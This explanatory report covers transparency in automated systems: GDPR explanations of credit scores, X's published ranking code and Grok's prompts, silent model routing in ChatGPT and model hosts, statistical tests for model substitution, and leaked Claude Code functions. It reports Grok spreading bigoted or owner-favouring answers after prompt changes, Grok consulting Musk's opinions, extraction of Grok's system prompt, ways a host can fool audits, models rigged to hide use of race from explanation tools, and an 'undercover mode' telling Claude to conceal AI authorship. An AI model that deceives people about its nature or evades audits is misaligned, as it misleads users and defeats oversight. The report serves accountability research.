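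A separate test on reoffending and loans used models deliberately rigged to conceal their reliance on race or gender. These models use the sensitive attribute on real people but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create. Rule of Thumb, which relies only on outputs for real cases, identified the concealed attribute as the most important more than 89% of the time in each of ten experiments, while SHAP and LIME did so more than 5% of the time only once.

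The method avoids the dispute over stand-ins because it measures only which facts help to predict the output, not which facts the system uses. If Black defendants tend to get higher COMPAS scores because they are younger, race will help to predict the score whether or not the formula includes it. This may be enough for regulators in some cases. Rawal and colleagues argue that the European Union's competition rules for large platforms do not strictly require proof of cause. But Loomis could not have used the method to find out what raised his score.

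### An explanation ordered by a court

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to explain the score or to justify its refusal adequately.

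CK still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had given her nothing new. The information the company had given her also appeared to be false. It said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and supplied a score indicating very good credit, but the assessment it sent to the phone operator had led to a refusal. CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court what the company owed her.

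The legal basis was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects, the GDPR entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unlike the newer disclosure laws for developers of large AI models, it gives individuals a right to an explanation of their own case. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score counts as this kind of automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A score to which a judge gave little or no weight would therefore not qualify.

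On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain even a complex system. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

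Suppose that a credit agency uses a formula with forty coefficients. It gives an applicant 33 points, and the phone company requires 45. Sending her the formula would not satisfy the ruling, since she could not tell from it what had counted against her. A letter saying that the agency had weighted all her data equally would be easy to read, but would fail if the agency had not done so. An explanation like this would probably pass:

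> We used your date of birth, address, how long you have lived there and your payment record. You scored 33, and the phone company requires 45. Living at your address for less than a year lowered your score by 12 points, and an unpaid bill from March lowered it by 10. You would have scored 45 and passed if you had lived there for at least a year, but without the unpaid bill alone you would have scored 43, which is not enough.

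The applicant can now check when she moved in, dispute the bill or apply again later. The agency can produce the letter by rerunning its formula with one answer changed, which the researchers in Florida could not do.

The letter, like the hypothetical bank's explanation, could be correct in every figure and still leave out a deduction for her postal district. The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to be able to check for such omissions herself, using the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice did not require a company to hand over all of this, and noted that the GDPR does not necessarily oblige it to disclose its full algorithm.

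A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Loomis had no equivalent procedure, and the Wisconsin court ruled on his appeal without requiring Northpointe to show anyone the weights.

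This protects CK only if the authority or court examines the material closely enough to notice a missing factor, and the Vienna court needed an outside expert even to work out what to ask for. The Court of Justice did specify that if the Vienna court found that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the company had to explain why. The ruling came more than five years after CK won her original judgment.

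## Published code and prompts: X's feed and Grok

Twitter voluntarily published much of the code that chooses posts for its users on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X. In 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, also began publishing the system prompts of Grok, its chatbot, which replies to users on X. Outsiders can now read parts of both systems word for word, but they still have to test the rest or rely on what the companies say about it.

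Musk said the test of the code release was whether outsiders could work out "with reasonable accuracy" which posts people would probably see, as quoted in BGR's *Making Good On Elon Musk's Promise, Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm*.

### The code Twitter published in 2023

The code concerned the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, called it a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most large platforms use. A model estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the software adds up the estimates:

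score = Σ weight of reaction × probability of reaction

Twitter published some of the weights in an accompanying file. A reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster then responded to the reply in some way. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a holiday photo and no chance of replying to it. With a like worth 1, the photo scores 0.30. A provocative post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.02, or 0.64, so it ranks higher.

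The code also multiplied the scores of posts by people who paid for a blue checkmark, by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. If the photographer subscribed, the photo would score 1.20 with followers and 0.60 with everyone else. Musk had already announced that subscribers would get a boost, but the code showed how large it could be, according to a post published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

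The code for a label called "author_is_elon", which checked whether a post's author was Musk, got more attention. Sourcegraph's *Liveblog* (2023) reproduced it. Other labels marked "power users", Democrats and Republicans. Twitter said it used these labels only for statistics, and it soon deleted them. Anil Dash, a technology executive who dismissed the release as a political declaration, told Fortune (2023) that the truth about the labels was probably boring. The published lines did not show Twitter boosting Musk's posts, but unpublished code might have used the label to do so.

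Twitter left out the trained model, many of its inputs and the data used to train it. The percentages in the photo example are invented, and the release did not include enough information to calculate the real ones. Twitter said it had excluded code that would compromise users' safety and privacy or help bad actors. That is a fair reason for withholding some of its spam rules, but it does not obviously justify everything Twitter left out.

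### The 2025 update

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version of the code that X published in September 2025, which has roughly 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back until they found its source or could follow it no further in the published code. They found 13 dead ends, where code used to produce the feed depends on a model, list or setting that X did not publish.

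The published code omits the real values of the 30 ranking weights. It sets them all to zero, and the real values are supplied when the system runs. As published, the formula would give every post a score of zero. In the 2023 code, a subscription multiplied a post's score by two or four. Those fixed boosts are gone from the code that runs in the 2025 version, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. The 2025 code therefore shows that a subscription may affect the score, but not how.

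The update also lets X switch on a feature that uses Grok to label posts as spam, violent or low quality. Some of these labels can remove a post from the feed. The release does not include Grok's prompts or define the labels, so an auditor can't check what counts as low quality.

Another Grok label records a post's politics, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can log how many posts of each kind a particular user was shown. This logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X turned it on or what other X systems do with the logs. The Elon label raises the same problem, but political labels are more sensitive.

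Published code can also mislead readers when it includes unused parts. The code X published still contains parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed no longer uses, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who did not check whether anything still called this code could accuse X of something it had stopped doing.

Even a complete release would not show whether X runs the code it publishes. In 2023 Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had only two substantial updates since its release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025.

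### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new algorithm within seven days and to do so again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land. X published the code on 20 January in a separate repository. A copy of the project's front page lists one dated update, from 15 May.

The new system ranks posts with Phoenix, a model adapted from Grok-1, an older language model that xAI had released openly. Phoenix uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict 15 possible reactions to each post, including blocking or reporting the author. The software again multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions. X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". If so, the code no longer contains the kind of rule that made the 2023 release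 informative. Any preference for subscribers or for one kind of politics would now be in Phoenix's trained weights, where nobody can find it by reading.

The May update included a small trained version of Phoenix, so outsiders can run the whole process on their own computers. This is an advance on 2023. But X describes it as a "mini" model with two layers, and its rankings may not match those of the model that serves the feed.

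X has not made clear which release people should rely on. Bekavac and Mayer chose to audit the older repository partly because X's help pages and transparency materials still referred to it.

### What outsiders measured in the feed

The strongest evidence about the feed's effects comes from an experiment that did not rely on the published code. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on one feed for about seven weeks. They randomly assigned each person to the For You feed or a chronological feed of accounts that person followed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

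Among users of the chronological feed, those who switched to For You became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

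Switching from For You to the chronological feed had no significant effect on these views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that For You led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after switching. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not measure.

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds:

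| Share of posts | Chronological feed | For You feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Twitter had published its code months before this experiment began, but nobody could have worked out these figures from it. The experiment does not show what caused them. Conservative posts may have attracted more replies, subscribers, whose posts were boosted, may have leaned to the right, or X may have had a rule it did not publish. X has replaced the ranking system since 2023, so the figures may not describe the present feed.

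*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found a similar pattern. The default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party, while politicians from the governing SPD appeared in it one-twelfth as often as they posted. The study attributed the imbalance partly to engagement and partly to unknown factors related to party.

A tilt to the right also predates Musk. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which Twitter put about 2 million users on a chronological feed for comparison and found that its algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. Only the company could run a test of that size. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an independent study, used 20 automated accounts set up before the 2022 US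 midterm elections, and had to drop two because Twitter's restrictions left gaps in their data.

### The European Commission's fine

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists grounds including a paid checkmark that deceived users, an advertisement database that was unreliable and hard to search, and obstruction of researchers who wanted access to public data. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts. X was unusually open about its software, publishing code that the law had never required it to publish, but it failed to provide the data that outsiders need to study what the software does.

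X called the investigation flawed and appealed. According to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*, the EU's courts registered three cases on 16 February 2026, including one from Musk. In July the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve the advertising database, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then commission an independent audit.

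The Commission is investigating the ranking system separately. In January 2026 it extended its 2023 inquiry to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, EUbusiness reported. It also opened a new investigation into Grok itself, after users got the chatbot to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the DSA assessed Grok. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

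### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok's system prompt first caused a public dispute in February 2025. When users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, the reasoning it displayed included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump did. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real. He blamed a former OpenAI employee at xAI, who he said had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

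xAI had not yet published any prompts, and users found the instruction because xAI did not stop Grok from repeating it. Babuschkin's admission settles that the instruction existed. His account of who added it, and why, rests on his word alone.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began replying to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X early that morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The sudden start fits this explanation, since retraining a model would take much longer than editing a prompt. But xAI's statement did not name the person responsible or give the wording of the change, so outsiders could not verify the rest of the explanation.

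xAI then promised to review every change to the prompt, to monitor Grok around the clock and to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The published files could not settle what had happened on 14 May, because xAI released them afterwards. They show what xAI says it tells Grok from then on. GitHub also records every edit to a file, although this history covers the public copy and not the text that reaches the model.

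In July, the published prompt files showed that xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line from the public file the same day, and many observers thought the line had caused the posts.

xAI gave a different explanation a few days later. It said that an update to code upstream of the Grok account had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing the results. Outsiders could not repeat these tests on the bot as it had run that day. If xAI's explanation is right, the running bot was following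 instructions that came from outside the published prompt, and people who read the public file were looking at the wrong text.

xAI also said that the failure was independent of the underlying language model. The prompt files cannot confirm this, because they do not cover training. Bekavac and Mayer note that on 21 June Musk had asked X users to supply "divisive facts" for training Grok. Nothing public shows whether those replies had any part in what happened in July.

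The last episode began on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, when xAI released Grok 4. Users who asked for its opinion on controversial subjects noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's first. Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and watched it search X for Musk's posts about the conflict. He then got Grok to print its system prompt, which contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and guessed that it arose because the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He also noted that asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, could give a different result.

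xAI's explanation was close to Willison's. It said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The visible searches support this, though a model's displayed reasoning is not always a faithful explanation of its behaviour. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt that Grok's answers should come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In this case the prompt may have been published in full and still could not have warned anyone, because the behaviour did not come from an instruction.

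### Published and running versions

xAI and X argue that they disclose more than their rivals. Babuschkin said in February 2025 that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. When X released its new ranking code in January 2026, Musk admitted that the algorithm was "dumb" but said that no other social media company let the public watch it being improved.

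The claim that X is unusually open is strongest for its feed. Bekavac and Mayer write that Twitter was the first very large platform to publish its recommendation code in such detail, and they could do their audit only because X chose to release the code. Facebook's ad explanations never gave outsiders anything comparable. The claim is weaker for prompts, since Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its own apps.

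Nobody appears to have published a comparison in 2026 between the prompts on GitHub and the ones Grok runs on. Anyone with an account could attempt one by asking Grok for its instructions many times, as Willison did once, and checking the answers against the public file. Getting the same wording every time would be good evidence that the published text reaches the model. An unpublished sentence that kept appearing would be a strong lead, although a model can invent instructions as well as omit them. The test could also miss a brief change. The old instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts were active for only 16 hours, so a comparison run a day earlier or a day later would have found nothing wrong. Only xAI's records of the text it sent to the model could show which instructions Grok received during those hours.

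## Which model answered: silent switching in ChatGPT and on model hosts

A published system prompt, such as Grok's, does not show which model receives it. In late September 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT found that some of their messages were going to a different model from the one they had selected. Many companies sell access to models they did not build, and their customers may also get a different model from the one they chose. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such switching that need only black-box access.

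### ChatGPT's safety routing

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used a router to pick a model for each message. Willison (2025) quotes an 8 August update in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the router had broken down for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and said that paying subscribers could keep using the older GPT-4o.

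Seven weeks later, some of those subscribers doubted that they were getting it. *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025), a personal blog post, quotes an account that dates the first complaints to the night of 25 September. The screen still showed the model people had chosen, whether GPT-4o or a version of GPT-5, but the replies seemed to come from a different one.

A change of tone is weak evidence of a switch, but users also found stronger evidence. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes replies labelled "GPT‑5 used" in conversations set to GPT-4o. On 27 September, someone published an investigation on X that used telemetry, the technical data an app exchanges with the company's servers. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by an independent author, the data showed messages going to a model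 called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system might switch to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The system routed each message separately, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

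OpenAI had disclosed this kind of routing in advance in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September. The company wrote that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected", explaining that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. But the post gave "acute distress" as its example, and its readers would hardly have expected a switch in the middle of creative writing, one of the settings described in the forum complaint. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not particularly clear when a switch happened, and one subscriber called the model picker "basically UI theater".

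Asking the chatbot to identify itself is a poor substitute for a label on the screen. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several openly released models about their identity. The models usually knew their family name and developer, but they gave details such as their size correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt stating that the model was Meta's LLaMA, models from other companies generally said they were LLaMA. ChatGPT can answer correctly if OpenAI supplies the right name, but the user is then relying on OpenAI's word again.

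OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that on 3 October 2025 the company began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which it had retrained to recognise distress, whenever the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the arrangement can't still be running in that form. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training, and short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another, but does not mention switching models.

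### Model names and labels in 2026

ChatGPT users now choose a model and a thinking level, but the model name they pick can refer to more than one model. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, updated in early December 2026, "Latest" means GPT-6.2 at most levels for users who have received the GPT-6.2 update. Users who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at most levels and GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" level.

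The help page also says that when subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. For people who reach other thinking limits, the page says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". The page does not mention routing for emotional topics, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI still does this.

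In February 2026 OpenAI also introduced a fallback in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that safeguard classifiers looked for signs of hacking and sent suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, much as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of Codex notified users of the switch, and the company promised notices elsewhere within days. On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and turned on its logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had completed a request. The subscriber's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), is good evidence of a switch, since OpenAI confirms that the logs record which model responded, but the post doesn't show what triggered the switch.

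A company can also keep the same model but have it do less work. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time at two of GPT-5.2's settings because, it said, users preferred faster answers. By mistake it also shortened the "Extended" setting, so people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February. A label naming the model would not have revealed the change.

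Other reports remain unexplained. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a forum user complained of receiving only GPT-5.4 after selecting GPT-5.5. Another user replied that the same message was labelled GPT-5.5 in the phone app and GPT-5.4 on the web. At least one label must be wrong, but this alone does not establish which model wrote the message. In *GPT-5.6 Luna appears in my usage statistics*, a user found that their September 2026 figures included a model they had never selected, and wondered whether the chart measured something other than visible replies.

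### The drop in Claude's quality in 2025

Users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025, and some suspected the company of deliberately weakening the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed three overlapping infrastructure faults.

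From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change began to increase the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

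On 25 August a misconfiguration began causing Claude to occasionally produce text that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in the answer to an English question. In the same week Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each next word and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips. The bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated operations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

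Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because complaints kept increasing.

The users were right that something had changed, and nobody has shown that Anthropic did it on purpose. The explanation comes from Anthropic itself, but it is much more specific than a denial. For example, Anthropic reported that the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service. A customer who sent the same prompts to Amazon's service and Anthropic's own on 31 August could have checked whether Amazon's version did better, but that test could not have shown whether a drop in quality was deliberate.

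### Comparing two sets of answers

Outside tests work best on hosts, which are companies that run openly released models such as Meta's Llama on their own computers and charge for access. A host can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the right one, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. Customers can obtain the genuine model and compare its answers with the host's, which ChatGPT users cannot do.

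Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester chooses prompts and collects answers to them from the genuine model and from the host, using the same settings. The paper used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. Because a model's answers vary, the test compares the overall pattern of answers and does not require identical answers.

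To measure the difference, the test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same word fragment or character. This count is their similarity, k. The distance between the two sets of answers is:

distance = average similarity of two genuine answers + average similarity of two host answers − 2 × average similarity of one genuine and one host answer

In symbols, with p and p′ standing for answers from the genuine model P, q and q′ for answers from the host's model Q, and E for an average, this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

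MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Suppose two genuine answers match at 12 positions on average. If the host runs the same model, the other two averages should also be 12, and the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12), or zero. If the host's answers match one another at 15 positions on average but match the genuine ones at only 10, the distance is 12 + 15 − (2 × 10), or 7.

The distance between two small samples from the same model will rarely be exactly zero, so the tester has to know how large a distance could arise by chance. To estimate this, the tester can pool the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. In their audit of hosts, Gao and colleagues accepted a 1% risk of a false alarm per test.

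They first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantizing them or adding a hidden statistical watermark to their text. With ten answers per prompt, its median power was 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It always detected a switch between unrelated models. Telling Llama models apart was harder, with power of around 75% for some pairs.

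In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine hosts. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Hosts commonly run these models at one of two levels of precision, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those produced by Meta's published weights at both levels. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

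Failing the test shows that a host's answers differ from the genuine model's, but the host may not have substituted another model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But in the samples that Gao and colleagues printed, its answers stood out mainly for being repetitive. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it gave the same publisher and year each time, while the original's answers varied. A host could cause this repetition in the genuine model by making it favour likelier words, although the researchers had explicitly requested the standard setting.

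Only two hosts, Fireworks and Together, had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers, and Together passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. The paper declares this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

### How a host can pass

The test depends on the host treating the tester like any other customer. Cai and colleagues studied what happens if it doesn't, and found that a host that switches models on only some requests, chosen at random, is much harder to detect than one that switches on all of them.

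The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler test that compares how often two models answer questions correctly. Suppose the genuine model gets 80% right and the cheap substitute 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester has to put n questions to the genuine model and n to the host, where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

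With accuracies of 80% and 70%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 questions each. If the host switches only one request in ten, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one. The tester then needs 7.85 × 0.326 ÷ 0.0001, or about 25,600 questions each, nearly ninety times as many.

Cai and colleagues found a similar loss when they applied Gao's distance to mixtures of original and quantized Llama answers. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would by chance. For some smaller models, the test had little power even when every answer came from the quantized version.

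Quantization alone changes accuracy very little. On a large multiple-choice test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% in a quantized version. By the formula above, detecting that gap would take roughly 250,000 questions to each version. Programs that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish full-precision from quantized models' text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Even a difference this small could matter to customers, because similar average scores do not guarantee similar behaviour on every task. Cai and colleagues warn that small changes to a model might affect its safety or introduce biases.

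A host could also recognise well-known test questions, send them to the genuine model and use the cheap one for everything else. Asking more questions from the same published test would not expose this. Testers can write their own questions, but a host may still notice one customer sending the same prompts repeatedly. A host that keeps its settings secret can also blame a poor score on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

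An honest host can also fail Gao's test, because differences in chips and software can increase the distance the test measures. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with randomness turned off. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the copies, probably because of such differences.

The sample-size formula assumes that switching is random, but in 2025 it was not random in either ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI's router responded to the topic, so 25,600 mathematics questions might never have triggered a switch, while a few dozen messages about a bereavement might have been enough. Anthropic's routing was sticky, so a tester with one account could have reached a correctly configured server every time, or a faulty one repeatedly, and either result would have given a misleading estimate of the overall rate. The tester would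 have needed to use more accounts, because asking more questions from the same one would not have fixed the problem.

Log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each word, make small changes much easier to detect. But the tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and the service has to provide the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI provided them for the 20 most likely words at each point, while Anthropic and Amazon's hosting service provided none.

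### Newer tests and hardware attestation

Research in 2026 has concentrated on resellers, which offer access to well-known models through their own services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to three resellers, along with a separate method that tries to identify a model from its style of answering, and the two methods broadly agreed. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to science and mathematics questions that differed measurably from those of OpenAI's own service. According to the study, a reseller that passes the test may still be dishonest, because the test covers only the questions asked.

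*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with stored fingerprints of 16 models to estimate which model is answering and what share of requests the reseller has switched. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a service applies the amount of reasoning the customer paid for, without a genuine copy for comparison. Such a check would suit cases like the shortened thinking time in GPT-5.2, where the model name was correct.

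Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model a host is running without testing its answers. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the host's other software cannot alter. The hardware produces a signed record of the program and weights loaded there. This record includes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the one published for the genuine model. Mixing in a cheaper model or recognising test questions would not help a dishonest host, provided every answer comes with such a record.

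Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model running on a single Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced 943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, against 971 without protection, a drop of under 3%. With one request at a time, the drop was about 15%. A purely mathematical proof that the right model ran is much slower. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model far smaller than any Llama.

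The main obstacle to attestation is that the host has to agree to it. Customers must also trust the chip manufacturer, and the software around the model has to be open enough for outsiders to confirm what the hash covers. If a model's weights are secret, a matching hash would show that the same file was running as before, but customers would still have to trust the developer about which file belongs to which product name. A record attached to each reply could have shown ChatGPT's users that a message about their feelings had gone to another model, but attestation would not have told them why.

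## Functions hidden from users of Anthropic's Claude, March to July 2026

Anthropic says the faults that weakened Claude in August 2025 were accidents. Between March and July 2026, outsiders learned of several functions that Anthropic had built deliberately and that the people affected could not see. A packaging mistake revealed some of them, Anthropic announced one deep in a system card, and a developer found another by reverse-engineering their own copy of Claude Code.

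### Undercover mode and decoy tools

Companies often compress a program's code before distributing it, which leaves it working but hard to read. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a file that translates the compressed code back into its original form. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Chaofan Shou found the file and posted the decoded source, more than 512,000 lines, on X. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied it more than 40,000 times. The company blamed human error and said the leak had exposed no customer data.

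As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the leaked code was the harness, not the model. Readers could see the instructions Claude Code gave the model and the data it sent to Anthropic, but not Claude's weights or the software on Anthropic's servers.

One file, copied in *source dump of claude code*, concerned an "undercover mode". It contains instructions that the harness adds when Claude describes a change to a public software project. Anthropic told Claude to write these descriptions "as a human developer would". Claude must not mention Anthropic's code names, unreleased model versions, internal tools or the phrase "Claude Code". It must also leave out any sign that the author is an AI, and the line crediting Claude as co-author.

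Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported this without saying whose copies of the program did it, so readers could easily assume that all copies did. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, replied that the mode works only for Anthropic's employees. The file supports this. Each function first checks for a user type called "ant", which Anthropic sets when it builds the program. According to a comment in the code, the build process removes the employee-only parts from customers' copies. In employees' copies, the mode is on unless the program recognises the project as an internal one, and no setting can force it off. Employees see a notice the first time it switches on by itself.

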